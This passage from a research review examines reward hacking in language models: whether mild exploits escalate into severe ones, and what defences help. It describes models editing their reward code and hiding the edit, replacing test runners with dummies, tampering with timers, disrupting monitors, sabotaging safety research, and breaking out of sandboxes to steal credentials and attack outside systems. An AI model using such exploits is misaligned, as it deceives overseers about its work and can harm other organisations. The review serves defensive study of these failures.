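A long series of repairs matters more if new exploits do more harm than a critique that repeats itself, and some researchers expect the exploits to get worse. Wang and colleagues' survey describes reward hacking in large models as "an escalating hierarchy of mechanisms". This hierarchy sorts exploits by kind and doesn't measure how any one model changed.

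Escalation could mean that learning mild exploits makes a model more likely to use severe ones. It could also mean that repairs remove mostly mild exploits and leave the severe ones, or that more capable models find worse exploits regardless of what they learned earlier. Each of these could be true without the others.

Researchers have not agreed on a scale for severity. Roughly, a mild exploit, such as flattery, affects only the model's answer, while a severe one alters the checker, damages other systems or conceals what the model did.

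### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether mild exploits lead to severe ones. The researchers trained a model on a *curriculum*, a series of environments that allowed increasingly blatant cheating. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. In the last environment, where the researchers never trained it, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the function that computed its reward.

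The model trained on the curriculum edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. If that model's true rate had been 3 in 100,000, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Even at that rate, the curriculum would have made tampering more than 40 times as likely.

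This is not a cascade, because nobody closed the earlier exploits and tampering never became common. But the curriculum made the model more likely to tamper, which could matter if training then rewarded tampering. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which used 256 rollouts per step, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 cases per step took hold. At a rate of one in 730, tampering would occur about 0.35 times per step in a run of that size, and nearly three times per step with 2,000 rollouts. The threshold came from a small model on mathematics problems, so it is only a rough guide here.

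The researchers also trained the model to stop being sycophantic, as developers might well do if they noticed the flattery. This reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, while training for harmlessness made no significant difference. Suppressing a mild exploit therefore made a severe one rarer. This is evidence against the reading in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), which cites the experiment as showing that training against easy exploits makes models develop subtler ones.

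In the worked model with two exploits, closing A helped B because they competed for the same reward. Flattery and tampering, by contrast, belonged to different environments, and tampering earned no reward in training. They probably shared some general tendency to cheat, which the retraining weakened.

The setup also favoured tampering. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic did not claim that models in use at the time would behave this way.

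### Models that already knew the exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training by using coding environments from the company's production systems. The models didn't have to discover the exploits, because the researchers had described them in the prompt or in invented documents used for earlier training. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests could run.

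After learning to hack, the models also deceived people, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research. Rogero notes that training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) taught exploits even more directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on short, artificial conversations in which an assistant cheated on tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models then cheated more blatantly and on more realistic tasks. Some also became misaligned in other ways. But the models were imitating chosen examples, so no checker determined which exploits spread.

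#### A reproduction with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with models that anyone can download. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three exploits, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Both Olmo models learned to hack reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

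The researchers then gave the hacking models a set of misalignment tests. One of these, called Frame Colleague, produced most of the bad behaviour.

| Model | Overall score | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

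The last column assumes that the overall score is a simple average of six tests, with two scored at zero. This assumption matches the published figures. Without Frame Colleague, the two model sizes look similar.

For Olmo 32B, the overall rise was significant compared with a model trained the same way but with the exploits disabled. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, partly because the comparison model had also become slightly misaligned. Training on the documents may also have contributed to the rise, since the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B rose after that training and before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not find this early rise.

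Many of these tests also measure bad behavior other than exploits. A model that frames a colleague, for example, hasn't necessarily raised its score. The experiments are therefore better evidence that hacking can make a model behave worse in general than that severe exploits follow mild ones.

An exploit can also become harder to detect without becoming more harmful. In some training runs, Golechha and colleagues added a penalty to keep the policy close to its original version. The models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They also showed less misalignment beyond the hacking itself than models trained without the penalty.

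### Models that found the exploits themselves

Yudelson and Ivanov never told their models about the exploits, but both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B began hacking often. Even so, both models' scores stayed near zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

One of their environments shows how a more drastic exploit can arise. They designed it so that no single trick would work on every task. For example, some tests couldn't be overwritten, and others didn't reveal the expected output. Both models still found an exploit that worked on every task, which was to replace the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success.

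This exploit tampered with the machine and worked on every task, yet it didn't become the most common. GPT-OSS mostly overwrote tests or copied expected outputs, and Kimi mostly wrote the expected outputs directly into its code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the universal exploit might have become dominant in a longer run, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits with lower exposure take longer to spread. Training doesn't favour an exploit for being severe, but it may favour one that works on every task, as exploits that take control of the checker often do.

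The trained models were also less persistent than one might expect. In unfamiliar environments, they often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

#### A larger experiment

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report much worse behaviour. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

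This is the strongest evidence that practice with exploits in training can lead to far more serious ones elsewhere. But comparing the model with its earlier version doesn't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more reinforcement learning. A model trained for just as long on environments with the exploits fixed would be a better comparison.

The model seemed aligned where no grader was apparent. It also showed no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. Yudelson and Ivanov's models likewise misbehaved mainly where they could work out how to score. The larger model went much further to get the score, possibly because of its greater ability, the amount of training or the environments.

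### What remains after a warning

A repair could also make the remaining exploits more severe on average without making any model worse. Gomez gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty checkers, which rejected some correct solutions or relied on bad test data. An agent could *hardcode* an answer by returning a stored value instead of computing one, or *tamper* with the test files.

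Gomez tried two measures against this: a written policy that prohibited both exploits, and an *escalation channel*, a tool that let the agent report a faulty test instead of working around it. Under each arrangement, eight models made 45 attempts each, for a total of 360.

| Measures | Hardcoding | Tampering | Tampering as a share of all hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 41% |
| Escalation channel | 32 | 22 | 41% |
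| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 66% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 79% |

With both measures, the number of tampering hacks fell from 35 to 15, but tampering's share of all hacks rose from 41% to 79% because hardcoding fell more, by 92%. An agent facing both measures was less than half as likely to tamper as one facing neither.

The escalation channel alone left the mix of hacks unchanged, so the shift came from the written policy. Part of the shift may reflect which models stopped hacking. The three OpenAI models had no text-editing tool and made only one of the 95 edits to test files across the four arrangements, so nearly all their hacks were hardcoding. When they stopped, tampering would have made up a larger share of hacks even if no other model had changed. All 19 hacks that remained with both the policy and the channel in place came from two Gemini models.

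Tampering was also less harmful than it sounds, because the agent submitted a correct solution in 70 of the 95 cases. Some agents may have edited a test because it was wrong, but they did so without permission and, under the written policy, against instructions.

Gomez changed the agents' instructions and tools but didn't train them, so the experiment could not produce a cascade. With further training, the 15 remaining cases might earn reward and spread. The experiment shows that a rising share of severe exploits after a repair is not evidence that the repair produced them.

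### Do more capable models find worse exploits?

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that models used to stumble on exploits by accident but now often reason about how to fool an evaluation. In one example, OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. After several failures, it rewrote the script to copy the original model and add random noise, so the copy would look trained.

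In another example, o3, a later OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It first copied the output of the reference program. After further revisions, it tampered with the timer, which let it record any running time. The exploit became more drastic within a single attempt, without any training in between.

The post offers two explanations. More reinforcement learning may teach models to persist and to think about how they are scored. Many of the exploits were also too difficult for earlier models, even if they were inclined to cheat. The examples support the second explanation well, because a model must be capable of an exploit to use it. They are weaker evidence of a trend in how often models cheat, since people tend to share the most elaborate cases.

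Comparisons across models give mixed results. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, generally found more hacking in more capable models, but not among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, also generally showed more cheating by more capable models, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses longer programming tasks, showed less hacking by more capable models. These comparisons measure how often models hack, and a model could cheat less often but more seriously.

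METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened in an evaluation, it is not an example of a cascade during training.

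### Severity after a patch

The spread from mild to severe exploits is most relevant to cascades because it concerns how one policy changes during training. If practice with mild exploits makes a severe one less rare, training can reinforce the severe one sooner after developers block the mild ones. Differences between models are less relevant, unless a policy becomes much more capable during a single run.

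The published repair histories don't show a clear rise in severity. In Ji and colleagues' medical cascade, the model first skipped searches and later switched to Chinese. A physician might well consider the skipped searches more dangerous, because the model then answered from memory. For the model that wrote critiques, repeating criticisms was no worse than the earlier problem of making too many. Ward and colleagues' penalised model removed a rule from a test, which is hardly worse than replacing the test.

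These policies had few ways to do serious harm. A coding agent that can run commands on a network has many more, so the same kind of sequence could end much worse.

Rogero describes such a case at OpenAI, based on a conference talk by Wallace and Dalton. For more than two months during training, models exploited an internal system for managing software. They first used it to exchange messages and later gained administrator control. After a crash revealed this in early July, OpenAI removed their access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to send messages through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after.

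The exploits became more serious before the patch, when the models went from sending messages to controlling the system. The next exploit was milder than the one OpenAI had just patched. The attack was far more serious, but it took place in an evaluation that involved several models, so it doesn't show what one policy learned from the patch. The earlier training incidents were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

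A prompt can also serve as a patch, but a strict one might backfire if the model learns to disobey it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports such an effect in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Yudelson and Ivanov tested for this effect by adding a prohibition partway through training that called hacking a clear sign of a broken model. Hacking and reward dropped briefly, then rose again. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on *ImpossibleBench*, but its scores on the tests of wider misalignment had barely changed.

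That experiment measured a policy's behavior before and after a single patch. To track severity through a cascade, researchers would need to measure it after each of several patches, on a scale chosen in advance, and compare the results with an unpatched run. The patches would also need to close exploits, because prohibiting an exploit leaves it available.

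## What can be done besides patching each exploit as it appears?

Patching usually starts after an exploit has spread. Developers can also look for faults in the checker before training, limit what the policy can access, or watch for new exploits during a run. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from runs with one exploit or one faulty checker, so it seldom shows how well they would work against a cascade.

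### Attack the checker before training

Before any policy trains on a checker, an attacker can search for wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by people for quality. Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests and the start of the project's own fix, then wrote up to three code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

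On 14 tasks, at least one of these changes passed. A pass doesn't prove the tests faulty, because the attacker sometimes writes the correct fix. Rajan therefore compared each passing change with the project's fix, running both on the same inputs unless they were essentially identical. On three tasks, every passing change was equivalent to the project's fix. On the other 11, the tests passed code that behaved differently from the fix. One such change returned the value that a test expected.

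| Attacker | Tasks that accepted different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the project's fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter, because code can differ from the project's fix and still be correct. Rajan also attacked a sample of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, and found that 2 to 4 of them were hackable.

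The result depends heavily on the attacker, so an audit may find no exploits only because the attacker was too weak. Repaired tests can also remain hackable. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and beat 23.

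Rajan found that automatic repairs need checking too. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 65 of 105 rejected the project's own fix. Such a test could make a cascade worse by lowering the reward for honest work, which gives the next exploit a larger advantage. A language model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan recommends running each new test on both the project's fix and the exploit, and keeping it only if the fix passes and the exploit fails.

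Some faults are easier to find without an attacker. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan damaged correct outputs in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that gave full reward when the requested locations were replaced with "not a number". The language model attacks had missed the faults in all five graders.

An audit can find several exploits before any of them spreads, which might shorten a cascade. But Rajan didn't train a policy on the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a trained policy would have found more exploits after the repairs.

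#### Measuring how a checker ranks answers

Another kind of audit tests whether a checker prefers better answers to worse ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate an answer's true quality. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. The program works out exactly which features determined the decision.

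The researchers built several worse checkers and tested each on prepared explanations of known quality. A checker's *selection error* is how often it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. A checker is *optimistic* if its scores are too high on average and *pessimistic* if they are too low.

One optimistic checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features could never lower an explanation's score, so the checker ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. A model trained with this checker learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871.

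The audit also correctly cleared a language model judge. The judge gave scores well above the true ones at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But its selection error was only 9%, and the policy trained with it reached a true score of 0.865. Training compared answers within a group, as GRPO does, so the judge's ranking of those answers mattered more than its average score.

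Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the results of their first set of runs as

lost quality ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error on the training tasks and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed enough to teach the policy anything. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, an optimistic checker would therefore cost about 0.18 in true score.

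When the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, optimistic checkers again did more harm, but β fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The harm from the same optimistic checker would then be only about 0.06. This kind of audit can therefore help developers choose between checkers, but it can't reliably predict how much damage a faulty one will do.

Each run used one checker, which nobody repaired during training, so the experiment doesn't test a cascade. Developers could easily repeat the audit after every patch, because the audit doesn't need the policy. But it can only reveal faults that the prepared answers expose. An audit of Ji and colleagues' medical checker would have needed some answers in Chinese to show how the checker treated them.

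### Keep exploits out of the starting policy

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, the examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve the arithmetic game. The researchers kept every example that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept contained a hack.

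This was enough to change what several models learned later. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning unless it had first been fine-tuned this way. The fine-tuned model hacked at a rate near zero before reinforcement learning and in about 96% of its answers afterward. When the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved more problems honestly than with any of the penalties or prompts they tried.

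The contaminated examples raise propensity, as Lyu and colleagues measured it. In the worked model with two exploits, making B ten times rarer at the start would delay its takeover from honest work by about 4.6 units of time but not prevent it. Clean examples may therefore protect a short training run much better than a long one.

They also can't remove exploits that a model finds on its own. Two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to hack with no fine-tuning. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target number to match a sum it could do, while the 7B model trained on hacked examples replaced the test. The researchers didn't close one exploit to see whether a policy that started from clean examples would find another.

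Cleaning the data requires someone to know which examples are hacks. That was easy in the arithmetic game, where a program could check every answer and the cleaning had to be done only once, but it is harder for real software. Rajan examined 873 examples from the data used to fine-tune an open coding agent. All of them had passed their tests with code that didn't match the reference fix, and a language model review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One of these recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Many of the other wrong fixes may have been mistakes rather than hacks, so the figure isn't comparable with the 1.2% in the arithmetic game, but it shows that passing the tests is not a sufficient filter.

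### Grade where the policy can't interfere

Developers can keep a policy from editing the tests or the reward file by grading its finished work in a separate environment. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for Beam, an open-weight model that the company trained on coding and other tasks. For command-line tasks, the agent and the grader originally shared an environment, but Reflection separated them because this setup was generally not robust to reward hacking.

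Separation doesn't make the submitted work safe, because a grader often has to run the agent's code. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming projects, describe attacks on early versions of their own graders:

| Attack | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process wrote a full reward into the reward file | Passed | Send the score through a channel the agent can't write to |
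| The program read the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run the agent's code without permission to read them |
| A configuration setting hid warnings about outdated code | Warning check passed | Record warnings inside the running program |
| The program stored its outputs and reused them | One function ran 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution | Change the inputs every time the function runs |

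Stricter permissions stop the first two attacks because they depend on access to the grader's files. The last two exploit what the grader measures and would work even in a perfectly isolated environment. Isolation also would not have prevented the exploits by Ji and colleagues' medical model, because those were in its answers.

Besides using isolation, Reflection removed copies of reference solutions from the projects and had a language model examine passing submissions and cancel the reward for hacks. For terminal tasks, Reflection also had an agent try a list of known types of hack, and it discarded every task the agent managed to hack. Discarding a hackable task removes all its exploits at once, but it also loses a task that might have taught the policy something useful.

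Zeng and colleagues repeatedly attacked their own graders and added a check after each successful attack. But they were building a benchmark, and they didn't train a policy against the graders between repairs. Reflection did train a policy, but its account of the move to separate environments gives no hacking rates from before or after the change. Neither case shows what a policy does after isolation blocks the exploit it used most.

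### Use a more accurate checker

A more accurate checker can close many exploits at once, including ones that nobody has identified. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this by comparing GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as graders. The grader decided which of the weighted criteria in a rubric each answer met.

To measure hacking, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the grader credited at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one. Three stronger models then judged the same criteria. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited weight that all three reject. Here is an invented example:

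| Criterion | Weight | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drug | 3 | Credited | Credited | All accept |
| Gives the correct dose | 2 | Not credited | Credited | All reject |
| Warns about alcohol | 1 | Not credited | Credited | All accept |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | Not credited | Credited | Two accept, one rejects |

The first criterion doesn't count because it isn't new. The other three criteria have a total weight of 4, and all three stronger models reject criteria that make up 2 of that 4, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The measure is cautious because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three models reject it.

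On science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader but stayed between 19% and 28% with GPT-OSS-120B. Medical questions showed a similar contrast. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader, was still improving when training ended.

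The researchers also sorted the grading errors into three broad kinds:

- giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36.0%)
- treating something unstated as if the answer had said it (34.6%)
- accepting a point that was related but not the one required (29.4%)

These proportions barely changed during training, and they were similar for both graders. Training with GPT-4o-mini produced more exploits of the same kinds, and no kind replaced another. This is evidence that a policy can keep hacking a fixed checker for a long time without a cascade, although categories this broad could hide changes within each kind.

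Even an accurate grader can only apply the rubric it has. After a model was trained on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

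The better grader reduced the total harm as well as changing its form from fooling the grader to exploiting the rubric. Overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weaker grader. The researchers trained each setup only once, and each run kept the same grader throughout, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if developers switched to a better grader after a policy had learned to fool the first.

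### Train an auditor against a hacker

The monitors in earlier experiments learned from examples that people had chosen or written. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a monitor on exploits that another model discovers. The checker is a *reward model*, trained on people's preferences to score answers, and it stays fixed throughout.

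The method has two stages. In the first, a model called the Hacker learns to earn high scores without detection, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor also practises on earlier exploits that it missed, so that it doesn't forget them when the Hacker moves on. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy with the reward

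adjusted reward = original reward × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how harshly the method treats doubtful answers. With γ = 1, an answer with a score of 10 keeps 9 points if A is 0.9 but only 1 if A is 0.1. The formula needs positive scores to work as intended, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

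| Training | Sycophancy | Coding answers that game the tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model is like a large patch based on everything the Hacker found. The Auditor reduced hacking further, and the model still improved at coding. Results for two other models were similar.

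The first stage resembles a cascade, because the Auditor keeps closing exploits and the Hacker keeps looking for new ones. But the actual policy trains against a frozen Auditor and could still move to exploits that the Auditor misses, as Ward and colleagues' policies did when facing penalties. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the Hacker had a stronger incentive to avoid detection than an ordinary policy does. For their main results, they measured one known kind of exploit per task, so these results can't rule out a move to another kind.

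The researchers saw hacking spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, and the increase sped up once the coding exploit had levelled off. This suggests that exploiting one checker can make other exploits more common before a policy meets the tasks where they would work. It isn't a cascade, because the sycophancy earned no reward.

### Find out when a new exploit begins

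Developers who notice an exploit early have less to undo, but they can't detect it from the reward alone. Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for superficial features such as self-praise. They considered hacking to have started when two conditions were both met: the reward exceeded the score without the bonus by a set amount, and the rewarded feature was common among high-scoring answers.

Applying 12 combinations of thresholds to each run gave a range of estimates for the step at which an exploit began, and the most common estimate was used. For self-praise, all the estimates fell between steps 478 and 492, but for a bonus that rewarded a particular format, they ranged from 301 to 443. An exploit can therefore spread so gradually that it has no clear starting point.

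This method needs a clean score and a known exploit, which developers don't have when they are looking for the next exploit in a cascade. The researchers also built an agent that searches ordinary training logs for signs of hacking, using only the prompts, answers, scores and step numbers. Each of their runs had a single planted bonus, so the agent never had to find a second exploit.

The exploitation rate may suit cascades better because it counts only newly credited criteria. An old exploit that has stopped spreading adds little to it, and a new one could show up even if nobody has named it. But three expensive models have to judge every criterion at every checkpoint.

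*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that takes less compute because it uses only the policy. The researchers show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop a run, but not to identify which exploit is responsible.

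### Continue training or restart after a patch?

After closing an exploit, developers can keep training the current policy, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again from the original model. Restarting takes more training, but a policy that has learned one exploit may already be more likely to produce others.

In the worked model, B takes over at once if developers close A at t = 20 and continue training. Returning to a checkpoint from t = 10 would delay this by 3.8 units of time, and restarting from the beginning would delay it by 13.8. Restarting gives developers more time to find B, but doesn't stop it from spreading.

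Hacking can also carry over to exploits the model never practised. *Countdown-Code* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the contaminated examples, trained it with reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, and then tested it on ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked had risen from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to replace the test in the game, but on the new problems it copied expected outputs into its code. If developers had closed the first exploit and then moved this model to such problems, it would have started with a strong tendency to use the second.

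The main reason to continue is that the policy may have learned useful skills along with the exploit, though how much there is to save varies. In the arithmetic game, some models got worse at solving problems honestly as hacking spread, but the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini kept most of its HealthBench improvement even after its score began to fall.

An earlier checkpoint may be a reasonable compromise, but even the best-performing one may already have the exploit, because an exploit starts growing before it is common enough to notice. For that medical model, the obvious choice would be a checkpoint near step 200, when its HealthBench score peaked, but much of the model's newly earned credit was already undeserved at the first measurement.

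Restarts have had mixed results. After Ji and colleagues started a fresh run, their model no longer answered in Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues' office training twice failed in the same way after returning to a recent checkpoint. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the main exploit from the first step, which was in effect a full restart, another soon took hold. However, they had planted this second exploit in the starting policy, so restarting could not remove it.

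None of these cases compares restarting with continuing. A direct test would start from the original model and from checkpoints at several later stages of its training, then give each the same amount of further training with the same patch in place. Repeating each run several times would show whether an earlier starting point prevents the next exploit or only delays it.
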